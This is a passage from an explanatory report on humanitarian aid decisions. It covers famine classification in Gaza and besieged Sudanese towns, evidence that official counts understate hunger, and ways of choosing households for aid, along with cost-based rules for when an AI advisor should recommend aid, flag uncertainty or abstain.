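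The measurements came from feeding programmes, vaccination campaigns and clinics instead of a random sample. The committee thought they understated malnutrition, because many of the children were already receiving food supplements. But children brought to clinics may be sicker than average, which would cause the measurements to overstate it.

The charge about deaths has more substance, although the committee did consider them. By 15 August Gaza's health ministry had attributed 240 deaths to malnutrition, and the latest five-day average was six a day. Even if all six had been in Gaza Governorate, and only a quarter of the Strip's 2.1 million people lived there, the rate would have been about 0.1 per 10,000 a day, compared with a famine threshold of 2. The committee warned that "the absence of data should not be interpreted as an absence of mortality." It inferred that the true rate was far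 higher, because many people were dying at home and doctors were recording injuries as the cause of death when malnutrition had stopped the wounds from healing.

Those reasons make a large undercount believable but don't show how large it was. The classification followed the published rules, which allow analysts to infer one of the three outcomes, and readers could see from the label "reasonable evidence" that they had done so. A reader can accept the classification and still regard the death rate as unproven. The evidence of extreme hunger was strong whatever the death rate was, and a planner needed little more than that to decide whether to send food.

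### Dilling, November 2025

Three months later, the IPC's Famine Review Committee reported famine in two besieged Sudanese towns, El Fasher in North Darfur and Kadugli in South Kordofan. Dilling, also under siege in South Kordofan, was probably in a similar state to Kadugli, but analysts had too little reliable data to classify it, according to Nutrition Insight's *Sudan famine confirmed*.

The gaps also lowered the projected national total. In one projection from the same round of analysis, the IPC (2025) expected the number of people in Phase 3 or worse to fall to 19.1 million. It attributed the fall mainly to analysts being unable to classify several areas of high concern, home to about 841,000 people. TheForecast therefore left out El Fasher and Kadugli, the towns with confirmed famines, as well as Dilling. Worldwide, the count of acutely hungry people fell from 343 million in 2024 to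 318 million in 2025, also mostly because of lost coverage and data, according to ReliefWeb's *Acute Food Insecurity in 2025*.

FEWS NET assessed famine in Dilling as "possible", a weaker label than "likely", and by early 2026 it was also using "possible" for Kadugli. Neither its analysts nor the IPC's could confirm a famine in Dilling, but the label gave planners a reason to keep the town near the top of the list.

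#### What later evidence showed

The Sudanese army broke the siege of Dilling on 26 January 2026. FEWS NET's *Famine thresholds no longer met, but credible risk of Famine persists* (2026) reports that a 90-kilogram sack of sorghum, which had cost as much as 800,000 to 900,000 Sudanese pounds, cost 40,000 in February. At the report's exchange rate, the price fell from well over $200 to about $11. Few families could have bought grain at the earlier price.

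In January an aid organisation surveyed people who had fled Dilling and Kadugli since November. Only 6% of households reported extreme hunger, and 15% of children were acutely malnourished, half the famine threshold. FEWS NET moved both towns down to Phase 4 but warned that the lower figures didn't necessarily mean recovery. Many people had probably died before January, and the survey covered only those who got out. Four-fifths of the households consisted only of women and children, and a third had received food aid since leaving.

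FEWS NET considers it highly likely that famine had already caused widespread deaths in Dilling. That judgement relies partly on the confirmed famine in Kadugli, so it isn't independent evidence about Dilling. Nobody measured hunger, malnutrition and deaths inside Dilling during the siege, and it is probably too late to establish whether conditions passed the famine thresholds. The available evidence supports classifying the town as "possible famine" much better than it supports leaving it unclassified.

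IPC analysts can warn about a place without classifying it. In February 2026 the IPC issued an alert in which it described the danger in Dilling and the nearby Nuba Mountains, called for immediate action, and stated that it was not classifying any area. By then the siege had been broken. In June FEWS NET (2026) again saw a credible risk of famine in Dilling and Kadugli.

### What the famine thresholds miss

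The survey of people who fled shows a weakness in the thresholds. As the frailest people die and families leave, rates among those who remain can drop below the famine line even if nobody is eating better. An advisor that read the change from Phase 5 to Phase 4 as an improvement might send the next convoy elsewhere.

The thresholds can also give conflicting results. In December 2025 surveyors in Um Baru, in North Darfur, found 53% of children acutely malnourished, far above the 30% threshold. Yet in Um Baru and neighbouring Kernoi, deaths from causes other than violence ranged from 0.58 to 1.05 per 10,000 people a day, well below the threshold of two. FEWS NET graded the area Phase 4. By arm measurement, the malnutrition rate in Um Baru was only 16.3%. The ratio that the committee used in Gaza would have converted that to 31%, so a conversion that works in one region can be very inaccurate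 in another.

Requiring a high death rate stops people from using the word "famine" loosely, but it also delays confirmation. The IPC acknowledges in its fact sheet that many people will have died by the time anyone declares a famine.

Somalia is the standard example. In the second half of 2010, as forecasts pointed to poor rains, FEWS NET and FAO's food security unit for Somalia began warning of a serious crisis. Large-scale funding arrived only after they classified famine in parts of the south in July 2011. The World Peace Foundation's list of past famine reviews (2025) records 490,000 people in Phase 5 and 1.8 million in Phase 4 during that famine. The epidemiologists Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson later estimated that about 258,000 people died because of the crisis between October 2010 and April 2012. UN officials have often said around half of them died before the declaration.

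Better data would probably have made little difference. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled most of the south and had banned many aid agencies, and donors feared that aid reaching its territory would break counter-terrorism laws. The warnings also didn't commit anyone to act, unlike Somalia's more recent risk reports, which were backed by a preparedness plan and a crisis fund.

### Do analysts exaggerate?

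Most IPC decisions concern the lower, 20% threshold between Phase 2 (stressed) and Phase 3 (crisis). Donors have long suspected analysts of inflating figures there to attract money. For *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*, a study in *Nature Food*, Michelson, Lentz, Baylis and colleagues interviewed 21 people who knew the IPC well and often heard this suspicion from them. When the researchers tested it, they found that analysts were undercounting hunger instead.

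The researchers first looked for an unnatural cluster of areas near the 20% line. Using 9,394 assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023, they counted the areas at each level of need, in steps of five percentage points. They then fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out levels near the line, to predict how many areas should be there. Analysts had placed 46% more areas at 15% than the curve predicted, 15% fewer at 25%, and 19% fewer at 30%. Analysts trying to attract money would instead have placed too many areas at 20% or just above.

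The manuscript then concludes that 46% of areas now in Phase 2 probably belong in Phase 3, but that doesn't follow. If 46% more areas are recorded at the 15% level than expected, about 32% of the areas at that level are surplus. The test gives no comparable estimate for areas recorded at 5% or 10%.

#### The missing 66 million

Their best-known figure comes from a different comparison, using the 1,849 assessments where they could see the survey indicators the analysts had used. These indicators often give different results. Suppose a measure of diet puts 10% of a district in crisis, a measure of hunger 20%, and a measure of how families are coping 36%. The average is 22%, which would make the district Phase 3. If the analysts settle on 15%, it stays in Phase 2, and the researchers count 7% of its people as missed.

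Across all these assessments, 293.1 million people were in crisis according to the averages, compared with 226.9 million according to the analysts. By this measure, the analysts missed more than one in five. Analysts assessed some places in several rounds, so the totals count some people more than once, and the ratio is more useful than the gap of 66 million. Only about 6.5% of that gap arose near the 20% line. Using the most severe indicator instead of the average raised the total to 488.2 million, which the researchers treat as an upper limit.

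The main weakness of the undercount finding is that nobody knows the true number. The IPC trains its analysts not to take a simple average of the indicators, because an indicator can mislead in some places. Eating wild foods, for example, is ordinary in some areas and a sign of desperation in others. The researchers still found an undercount when they left out one indicator at a time, so a single bad indicator can't explain it. But all the indicators come from what families tell interviewers, so they could all overstate hunger if families exaggerate in the hope of aid. Analysts may also have lowered their figures because they expected food aid to arrive. The researchers could check this only in Afghanistan, where they found weak signs of it.

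The study is therefore strong evidence that analysts don't inflate survey results, but weaker evidence that the true number of people in crisis is 29% above the official one.

#### When the indicators disagree

When indicators conflicted, analysts tended to choose a lower figure, and the undercount grew as the indicators moved further apart. Kathy Baylis, one of the researchers, suggests in UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity* that analysts fear being accused of exaggeration, so "when in doubt, they undercount." The motive is a guess because the researchers couldn't observe the analysts' meetings, but the pattern is clear in the data. The researchers found no undercount for Phase 4 and above, where they consider the guidance more straightforward.

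Models trained on official grades, such as the models Machefer and colleagues built, could pick up the same bias. If the grades are too low where the indicators conflict, the predictions of a model that matches them perfectly will be too low in the same places, and the error won't show up in its accuracy score.

### What an advisor should copy and avoid

The IPC reports severity and strength of evidence separately, and an AI advisor should do the same. Suppose the partners in the hill district found many children with dangerously thin arms in both villages they reached. The advisor could report that the district is probably in crisis or worse, that the evidence is weak because it comes from two villages, and that the district needs food and a survey team. The advisor shouldn't lower the district's rank merely because the evidence is weak.

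When the evidence can't support an exact grade, the advisor should give the lowest grade that it does support, as the analysts in Gaza did with "at least Phase 4". If it can't support even that, the advisor should leave the grade blank and attach a sentence on what is known, which should stay with the blank wherever the data are used. Totals should also include a count of people in unclassified areas. "19.1 million, plus 841,000 people in areas that analysts could not classify" is much harder to misread than 19.1 million alone.

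Where indicators conflict, the advisor should show the range and explain how it affects the choice, instead of settling on a cautious figure. In the example above, a planner should see that estimates run from 10% to 36% and that the district would count as in crisis on two of the three measures. Developers who train a model on past IPC grades should check those grades against the original survey indicators, especially where the indicators disagree.

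An advisor also doesn't need to treat the 20% line as the cutoff for aid. If 15% of people in a district of 500,000 are in crisis, 75,000 people need food. If 25% are in crisis in a district of 50,000, 12,500 people need food, but only this smaller district receives the crisis grade. An agency with rations for 20,000 people should look at the number and severity of cases in each district as well as the grade.

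Outside review is also worth copying, on a shorter timescale. Before a convoy leaves, someone who didn't help produce the ranking could spend an hour checking every district the advisor ranked last without a recent survey.

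## Choosing households: who is wrongly left out and who is wrongly included

If the convoy goes to the riverside district, the agency still has to work out which of thousands of families are short of food, usually without knowing what any of them earns or eats. Last month's survey can't identify them all because it covered only a sample. Most programmes choose households by one of four methods, or a mixture.

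| Method | How it chooses | What it needs | Whom it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | A formula predicts spending from assets and family traits | A survey to set the formula, then a visit or form for every household | Families nobody listed, and families who own a good house but have just lost their income |
| Phone-record model | A model predicts spending from calls, texts and data use | Phone companies' records and a survey to train the model | People with no phone, or with a SIM card they rarely use |
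| Geographic targeting | Everyone in the poorest areas qualifies | A poverty map, often made from satellite images | Poor families in better-off areas |
| Community selection | Residents rank their neighbours | A list of households and a meeting | Newcomers, lodgers and others whom the neighbours don't know |

Satellite poverty maps have the weakness of any model that stands in for a survey. *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* explains that researchers train a model where surveys have measured wealth, then apply it where none have. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2017) warn that household data may be a poor guide to how individual members live, so all of these methods may miss a child who eats last.

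### What a formula misses

To build a proxy means test, statisticians take a survey that recorded both spending and visible traits, and fit an equation such as

log spending = *a* + *b*<sub>1</sub> × rooms + *b*<sub>2</sub> × owns a motorbike + … + error

Staff then collect the same traits from every household, and the equation turns them into a score. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) tested formulas in Indonesia that used 49 traits and on average explained 48% of the variation in spending.

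Because the formula leaves about half the variation in spending unexplained, its scores are less spread out than real spending. If log spending follows a bell curve, a household two standard deviations below the mean will on average get a score only about one below. If an agency helps every household whose predicted spending is below the real spending cutoff for the poorest 20%, it will select only about 11% of households. It will then miss at least 44% of the poor, even if every household it selects is poor. The agency can reach the intended number by helping the 20% of households with the lowest scores, but it will still miss many poor households and help slightly richer ones instead.

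*A poor means test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2018) found the same weakness in data from nine African countries. Standard formulas helped to filter out people who weren't poor but also excluded many who were. Methods that concentrate on the poor end of the distribution, such as quantile regression, generally did better.

Formulas also react slowly to lost income, because houses and motorbikes reflect years of earnings. A family whose main earner fell ill last month still has the same roof, so the formula scores it the same. This matters more in a food crisis than in an ordinary anti-poverty programme, because in a crisis the agency is often looking for people whose situation has just changed.

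#### Jordan's 57 indicators

Jordan's Takaful programme pays poor families about $56 to $192 a month. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places. The National Aid Fund, which runs the programme, screens out ineligible applicants and ranks the rest on 57 indicators, using the application form and records from 37 government bodies.

Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) describes how some of these indicators can mislead. High electricity use counts against a family, although poor families may use more because they live in badly insulated flats with old appliances. Owning an old car also counts against a family, even in villages where people need one to fetch water. The formula counts only Jordanian family members, so it treats a Jordanian woman with a Syrian husband and three children as living alone.

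The application form also created errors. It rejected applicants whose expenses were too far above their income, and ten people told Human Rights Watch that they had changed their figures to avoid rejection. The Fund said it allowed a gap of about 20% and had set the limit because many applicants were reporting no income and high spending.

The Fund also replied that the only assets that exclude a family outright are a car less than five years old and a business worth at least 3,000 dinars (about $4,200), and that about a quarter of recipients own cars. The World Bank, which finances the programme, called it one of the most redistributive and cost-effective in Jordan. According to the government, the formula approximated households' poverty well in a simulation the Bank ran on survey data.

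Both sides could be right, because a formula may rank families fairly well on average and still go wrong for nearly every family with a foreign father. Better data wouldn't fix that error, which comes from a rule about whom to count. The 70 interviews behind the report, 36 of them with Takaful applicants, show how errors arise but not how common they are, and Human Rights Watch favours universal benefits over any targeting by poverty. But the Fund declined to release its full list of indicators and weights, so outsiders can't easily check its case.

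### What neighbours know

Neighbours can see much of what a formula misses, but they may also favour their friends. To find out how much each of these matters, Alatas and colleagues worked with Indonesia's government in 640 small neighbourhoods, averaging 54 households each. Poor households were to receive a single payment of about $3, a little more than a day's wage. The researchers assigned each neighbourhood at random to one of three methods:

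- In 209 neighbourhoods, government staff scored every household with a formula.
- In 214, residents met and ranked everyone. A facilitator held up cards with two households' names, asked which was better off, and pinned the cards along a string from poorest to richest.
- In 217, residents made the same ranking, then staff visited the poorest-ranked households, one and a half times as many as there were payments, and the formula made the final choice.

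The researchers had measured each sampled household's spending, so they could compare the choices with a poverty line of about $2 a day, adjusted for local prices.

| | Formula | Community | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly included or left out | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Poor households left out | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Very poor households left out | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| Non-poor households that were paid | 18% | 23% | 22% |
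| Cost per neighbourhood, counting residents' time | $153 | $110 | $213 |

All three methods missed about half of the poor. The formula's overall lead of three points might be due to chance, and it came mostly from households near the poverty line. The clearest difference is in the share of recipients who were wrongly paid (the inclusion error), which works out at roughly 41% under the formula and 48% under community selection.

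Residents nevertheless preferred their own lists. Neighbourhoods that ranked their own households made 60% fewer complaints than those that used the formula, and the programme's facilitators reported much less trouble handing out the money there. Public anger can stop a programme. In Indonesia's earlier national cash programme, more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part because of disputes over who was on the list.

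Part of the communities' apparent error was a disagreement about what poverty means. Residents ranked widowed households as poorer than others with the same spending, and gave more weight to a family's ability to earn. An agency handing out food might reasonably do the same, because a family that can't earn may go hungry next month even if it has enough food now. The agency should define need before anyone calculates an error rate.

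A formula can compare households in different villages, whereas a community ranking only shows who is poorest locally. The poorest family in one village may be better off than the average family in the next. The researchers fixed the number of payments in each neighbourhood in advance, so this advantage had no effect in the experiment. They calculate that the formula's lead would otherwise have doubled to about six points.

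Fatigue also affects residents' rankings but not a formula's. The meetings lasted 1.7 hours on average, and residents outperformed the formula on the households they ranked early but did worse later. They also had trouble ranking people they didn't know. At one meeting they couldn't place 19 of 67 households, and all 19 were lodgers in a boarding house. Residents might also be unable to rank displaced families who rent rooms in the riverside district.

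#### Favouritism

The experiment tested for favouritism directly. In half of the neighbourhoods that held meetings, the neighbourhood head chose up to seven local leaders, and only they could attend. Their lists were no less accurate than those from open meetings. Leaders and their relatives were less likely to get onto the list under community selection than under the formula, whatever their income.

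That is good evidence for small payments in peaceful places with publicly posted lists, but weaker evidence for a besieged district, where a month's food is worth far more than a day's wage and an armed group may control the committee. The researchers point out that $3 was not trivial, since more than 20 Indonesians had died in a crush in 2008 when a rich man offered the same sum to anyone who came. An agency that relies on a committee in a war zone should still check whether committee members' relatives appear on the list unusually often.

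Choosing households by formula doesn't end suspicion either, since people who can't see how the formula works may assume it is corrupt. In Jordan, 14 of the people Human Rights Watch interviewed were sceptical of the selection process, and nine of them believed that connections decided who got paid. Human Rights Watch could not verify this.

### What phone records can and can't show

Phone records are most useful when an agency has no register and no time to build one. Togo was in that position in 2020, when the government wanted to extend its Novissi cash payments to the rural poor during the COVID-19 pandemic. It used satellite maps to choose the 100 poorest of 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas. A model then used phone records to pick the poorest subscribers in those cantons.

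*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) compared this model with other ways of reaching the poorest 29% of people, the share the budget allowed, and also simulated a national programme. The figures below are exclusion errors.

| Method | Rural Novissi | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
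| Poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers only, Novissi's first rule | 78% | 76% |
| Proxy means test with a full register | No data | 37% |

The phone model beat geographic targeting by 2 to 14 points. A proxy means test would have done much better than the phone model, but Togo did not have the full, up-to-date register it would have needed. Novissi's first rule made sense for city workers during a lockdown, but in the countryside it would have done worse than a lottery.

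The researchers couldn't measure spending over the phone, so the rural figures treat a proxy means score as the truth. The 53% therefore measures how often one prediction differed from another, and the error against actual spending could be higher or lower.

#### Most people dropped out before the model saw them

The comparison also covers only people with phones. In rural Togo, surveys from 2018 and 2019 found that 71% of men owned a phone but only 33% of women did. Aiken and colleagues found that the model was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men, but they checked only households with phone records, so they couldn't count women in households without a phone.

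Many others never applied. About 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those who tried eventually succeeded, after four attempts on average. The model then identified 47% of the poorest. If these steps were independent, only about 14% of the poorest people would have got through all of them. A model that identified 60% would raise this to 17%. Getting twice as many people to try would raise it to 27%, if there were enough money to pay them all.

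An advisor that ranks applicants has data only on people who applied, so its error rate doesn't count most of the people in need.

Models that estimate poverty from phone records also become less accurate as they age. In Togo, using a model or phone records about 18 months old reduced precision (the share of chosen people who were among the poorest) by 10% to 14%. That would remove most of the model's advantage over geographic targeting.

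#### A direct comparison in Bangladesh

More recently, in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) compared formulas, communities and phone records in the same three sub-districts around Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh, which host large numbers of Rohingya refugees. They listed 106,000 households, measured spending in about 5,000 of them, and held community rankings in 180 neighbourhoods. The charity GiveDirectly then paid 22,000 households about $300 each.

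The formula identified the poorest households best. The phone model was much less accurate but did better than community selection, which again picked more widows and widowers. The test favoured the formula because the researchers fitted it to a new survey from the same area and didn't measure how quickly it went out of date. The test also favoured the phone model, because phones were common and the researchers could match phone records to 94% of surveyed households.

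The cost of scoring households can change which method is best. At the Indonesian price of about $2.70 per household, scoring a million households would cost $2.7 million, which is less than 1% of a $300 million budget but more than half of a $5 million one. The Bangladesh study estimates that phone records would be the best method for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes, mainly where the budget is small for the number of households to screen.

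These were cash programmes for poor people, and there is less evidence from emergencies. In 2025 the World Food Programme used phone records to find where newly displaced people had gone, which is a different task from predicting who is poor. The Center for Global Development post that describes this work doesn't estimate how many displaced people the records missed. *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* (Vinck and Pham, 2026) describes how political, gender and digital barriers can combine to shut people out, based on a digital cash and voucher programme in north-east Nigeria.

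### Households with no record

Families who fled the hills last month may not be on any list in the riverside district. An agency can still reach some of them by setting aside part of the aid.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 households are in need and the agency has 300 transfers. Under its formula, 180 transfers go to households in need and 120 to others, so exclusion error and inclusion error are both 40%. A hundred of the households have no record, and the formula selects none of them, although 60 are in need.

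An audit of recorded households alone would find 240 in need and 180 of them reached, an exclusion error of 25%. It would miss the 100% exclusion error among unrecorded households.

Suppose the agency takes 30 transfers from the recipients who only just qualified and gives them to unrecorded households by lottery. Since 60% of the unrecorded households are in need, an average of 18 households in need gain a transfer, and the number is usually between 14 and 22. If 35% of the recipients who lose their transfers are in need, 10.5 households in need lose out. On average, 7.5 more households in need then receive aid, and both error rates fall to 37.5%.

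In general, moving *k* transfers changes the number of households in need that the programme reaches by

*k* × (*p*<sub>u</sub> − *p*<sub>m</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>u</sub> is the share of unrecorded households that are in need, and *p*<sub>m</sub> is the share of recipients losing their place who are in need. The move helps if *p*<sub>u</sub> is larger than *p*<sub>m</sub>.

The agency should compare need among the unrecorded with need among the last recipients to qualify, not among all recipients. In this example 60% of all recipients are in need, the same share as among the unrecorded, so a manager who compared those two figures would see no reason to change anything. The share in need among the last to qualify will normally rise as the agency takes transfers from further up the list, and the agency should stop when that share reaches *p*<sub>u</sub>.

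Staff can estimate *p*<sub>u</sub> by visiting a small random sample of unrecorded households. If 12 of 20 are in need, the estimate is 60%, give or take about 19 points, and even the low end, 41%, is above 35%. Staff should also visit some of the recipients who only just qualified, to check the 35% figure. Local partners may first have to go door to door to list the unrecorded households so that those households can be entered in a lottery.

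The move can do harm if the unrecorded are mostly families who never registered because they didn't need help. If only 20% of them were in need, the 30 transfers would reach six households in need and take aid from 10.5 others. The search also costs money, and at a 35% need rate, the gain of 7.5 would disappear if the search cost as much as about 21 more transfers. But the calculation counts every household in need equally. If the unrecorded families are much hungrier, moving transfers to them could be right even if a smaller share is in need.

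### Appeals, and who doesn't make them

An agency can learn from appeals whom it missed and why. If many come from women with foreign husbands, an eligibility rule is probably excluding them. If many come from one village, a visiting team may never have reached it. An advisor could sort appeals by cause and place, and help staff find similar households that haven't appealed.

The advisor shouldn't assume that people who don't complain are satisfied. In Jordan, the National Aid Fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022. Yet in a 2020 survey by the Fund and UNICEF, 75% of applicants didn't know they could complain about registration, and 67% had never heard of the helpline. The survey didn't include people who had never applied, who probably knew even less.

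People who know they can appeal often still don't manage to. One man whose payments had stopped travelled about ninety minutes to the Fund's office, found dozens of people ahead of him, and went home. Another heard that the Fund had rejected him because its visitor couldn't find his house, and then that it was too late to appeal. People who have little time, little money for transport or trouble reading are the most likely to give up, and they are often the people an agency most needs to hear from.

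The Fund was also short of staff. It had 107 employees for the whole programme, so even if all of them had worked only on appeals, each would have had to handle about 934 in ten months. It reported a response rate of 98%, but that figure doesn't show how many mistakes the Fund corrected.

Vinck and Pham argue that AI shouldn't determine who gets aid unless people can appeal and someone has clear authority to reverse the decision. They also want reviewers to have records of the system's inputs and outputs and to understand its limits. Using a language model to sort the appeals is also risky. In their ongoing tests, models identified plainly stated needs, such as hunger, reasonably well, but did less well when fear or stigma shaped what people said. A woman who only hints that someone is threatening her could be given the lowest priority.

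An appeals system also works better if the person left out doesn't have to start the appeal. In the Indonesian experiment, staff posted the list of recipients in public places, such as food stalls and mosques, and left a box with anonymous cards. The cards included a question about whether any poor households were missing from the list, so a neighbour could report a family that would never have complained. The agency also needs to keep some aid in reserve for households whose appeals succeed.

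## When to recommend, flag or withhold a recommendation

A logistics officer facing a 20% chance of crisis might be right to send food today, send someone to look first, or send nothing, depending on the consequences of each mistake and how long a visit would take. An advisor needs a rule for turning its estimates into answers, and that rule has to start from those consequences.

### Chow's rule

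The basic rule comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which is about pattern-recognition systems that can reject a case instead of labelling it. The system should answer when the expected loss from a mistake is lower than the loss from rejecting the case, and abstain otherwise.

Suppose every mistake carries a loss of 1 and abstaining carries a loss of *c*. The system then answers "crisis" if the probability of crisis is above 1 − *c*, answers "no crisis" if it is below *c*, and abstains in between. With *c* = 0.2, it abstains between 20% and 80%. If *c* is above 0.5, it should never abstain, because a random guess has an expected loss of only 0.5. The system doesn't need an exact probability, because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes, 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer.

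Some agencies can't put a number on the harm of abstaining. They can instead cap the error rate among the cases the system answers, or set a minimum share of cases it must answer. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that, under all three approaches, the best system answers the cases where the expected harm from a mistake is lowest, up to some cutoff.

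### When missing a crisis costs more than needless aid

In aid, missing a crisis and sending aid that nobody needed rarely do equal harm. Suppose an agency assigns a loss of 10 to the first mistake, 1 to the second, and 0.5 to a field check that reveals the truth. If *p* is the probability of crisis, the expected losses are as follows.

| Action | Cost if there is a crisis | Cost if there is none | Expected cost |
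|---|---|---|---|
| Send aid now | 0 | 1 | 1 − *p* |
| Send nothing | 10 | 0 | 10*p* |
| Check, then act on the result | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If no check is possible, the agency should send aid when

1 − *p* < 10*p*, so *p* > 1/11, or about 0.09

At a 20% chance of crisis the agency should therefore send food, even though it will probably turn out that nobody needed it.

If a check is possible, it has to beat both of the other actions:

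- Checking beats sending nothing when 0.5 < 10*p*, so *p* > 0.05.
- Checking beats sending aid now when 0.5 < 1 − *p*, so *p* < 0.5.

The agency should check first anywhere between 5% and 50%. But a check takes time, and people go hungry while they wait. Suppose the delay costs a further 2 when the crisis is real. The expected cost of checking rises to 0.5 + 2*p*, and the limits become:

- 0.5 + 2*p* < 10*p*, so *p* > 0.0625
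- 0.5 + 2*p* < 1 − *p*, so *p* < 0.167

The range in which the agency should check first shrinks to a chance of crisis between about 6% and 17%, and above that it should send aid at once. At a 20% chance, then, the agency should check first if waiting is harmless and send food now if it isn't. Once the harm from delay reaches 4.5, the two limits of the range meet at 1/11 (about 9%), and checking first is never the better choice. A survey team can still travel with the convoy, and what it learns will help with next month's decision.

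Real checks can also be wrong. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how the physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out limits of this kind for imperfect medical tests. If the field check is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is a crisis, and the delay does no harm, the range for checking first is about 7% to 21% instead of 5% to 50%.

#### Malaria tests in Burkina Faso

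Clinics face the same choice when a patient arrives with a fever. In *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013) used data from earlier studies of 5,220 patients to calculate when a nurse in Burkina Faso should treat for malaria at once, test first, or do neither.

For children under five with a fever in the rainy season, treating at once was better than testing first. Malaria caused about 63% of their fevers, and testing made sense only if that share was 3.2% or less, because untreated malaria kills young children far more often than the drug does.

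For older patients, the recommendation depended on whether the researchers counted money as well as deaths, and on the price of the drug. Malaria caused about 25% of these patients' rainy-season fevers. When the researchers counted only deaths, the nurse should test anyone with a probability of malaria between 3% and 61%, which includes these patients. When they added the price of the test and the drug, and valued each death averted at €3,150, the nurse should neither test nor give the standard drug. But with a cheaper drug combination, at €0.14 a course instead of €2, the nurse should treat without testing.

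#### Who sets the costs

The numbers 10, 1 and 0.5 are illustrations. An advisor can estimate the chance of a crisis, but data can't determine how many needless deliveries are worth accepting to avoid missing a crisis. Manski (2026) makes the same distinction in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, where society defines what counts as welfare and researchers set out what could be true. The agency should choose the actual numbers, preferably with the people who receive aid, and write them down before it sees the rankings.

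The advisor can then show whether the answer depends on these values. If the harm from missing a crisis is set at 5 instead of 10, an agency that can't check should send aid when the probability of a crisis is above 17%. If the harm is set at 20, the cutoff falls to about 5%. The food-crisis warning system described in *CERES* (2026) applies a similar test to its own model. Changing the model's coefficients by 20% in either direction moved 4 of its 43 regions to a different alert level, and the system flags those four.

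In *Forecast-based financing*, Coughlan de Perez et al. (2015) proposed a way to choose early actions while accepting that some will be in vain. In *Bridging forecast verification and humanitarian decisions*, Lopez, Coughlan de Perez and colleagues argue that estimates of a forecast's value can in principle guide the choice of threshold, but caution that in real emergencies those estimates are accurate only under certain conditions.

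### When the probability is itself uncertain

Chow's rule assumes that the system knows the true probabilities. An advisor has to estimate them, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, warns that the rule is not appropriate then. A safer approach is to give the probability as a range and see which actions it supports. With the costs above, including the cost of delay:

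- If the range is 30% to 60%, sending aid is best throughout, and the advisor can recommend it without a special warning.
- If the range is 7% to 15%, checking first is best throughout. The advisor should abstain and say what the check needs to find out.
- If the range is 10% to 40%, the best action depends on where the truth lies. At 10%, sending aid costs 0.2 more than checking first. At 40%, checking first costs 0.7 more than sending aid. Sending aid is the cheaper mistake, so the advisor should recommend it and flag the range.

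A narrow range from a model that nobody has tested in besieged districts doesn't justify a recommendation without a warning.

### Why abstaining is never neutral

Because the default applies whenever the advisor abstains, abstaining costs whatever the default costs, unless somebody follows up.

Suppose the hill district has a 12% chance of crisis. Sending aid has an expected cost of 0.88, checking first costs 0.74, and sending nothing costs 1.2. Checking is best, so the advisor abstains and asks for a visit. If the default is no aid and the chance that anybody makes the visit is *q*, the expected cost of abstaining is

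0.74*q* + 1.2(1 − *q*)

This is below 0.88 only if *q* is above about 70%. Field staff have limited time, so in many offices the chance of a check will be lower than that. In those offices, the advisor would do better to recommend aid with a flag, although a check would be better still if somebody made it.

Changing the default can solve the problem. If the district keeps receiving last month's ration until somebody checks, the loss from abstaining is at most 0.88, the same as from recommending aid. An agency should choose the default for unanswered cases deliberately, and the advisor should state that default whenever it abstains, for example, "If nobody decides by Thursday, this district will receive nothing."

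### One convoy, two districts

The cost rule treats each district separately, which works only if there is enough aid for every district that passes the cutoff. Suppose five districts of similar size have crisis probabilities of 60%, 40%, 30%, 15% and 5%. With a cutoff of 1/11, the first four qualify for aid. If the agency has only two convoys, they go to the 60% and 40% districts, so the effective cutoff lies somewhere between 30% and 40%. If the advisor then abstains on the 40% district, its convoy goes to the 30% one. The advisor therefore has to compare districts when the budget is fixed.

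Comparing two places is harder when the agency knows much more about one of them. Suppose one convoy can go to District A, go to District B, or be split between them. Need here means the share of rations that would reach people who would otherwise go badly short. A recent survey puts A's need at 0.6. Nobody has surveyed B, but worst-case bounds and local partners' reports together put its need between 0.3 and 0.9.

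Regret is how much less good a decision does than the best decision would have done, judged once the facts are known. If the whole convoy goes to A and B's need turns out to be 0.9, the regret is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. With 20,000 rations, that means 6,000 fewer reach people in need.

| Decision | Regret if B's need is 0.3 | Regret if B's need is 0.9 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to A | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
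| Everything to B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Half to each | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

If a share *x* goes to B, the regret is 0.3*x* when B's need is at its lowest and 0.3(1 − *x*) when it is at its highest. The larger of the two is smallest at *x* = ½. Choosing the option with the smallest possible worst regret is the minimax-regret rule. Manski gives a general formula for places with need between a lower bound *L* and an upper bound *U*, when neither is certain to be needier:

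share to B = (*U*<sub>B</sub> − *L*<sub>A</sub>) / [(*U*<sub>B</sub> − *L*<sub>A</sub>) + (*U*<sub>A</sub> − *L*<sub>B</sub>)]

*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) explains that all the aid goes to one place only if that place would be the better choice under every possible value of the missing data.

The maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst case, would send everything to A because 0.6 is more than 0.3. It is a poor rule for thin data because losing a survey lowers a district's worst case, so a district can lose its food just because a survey is missing.

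#### When a split makes sense

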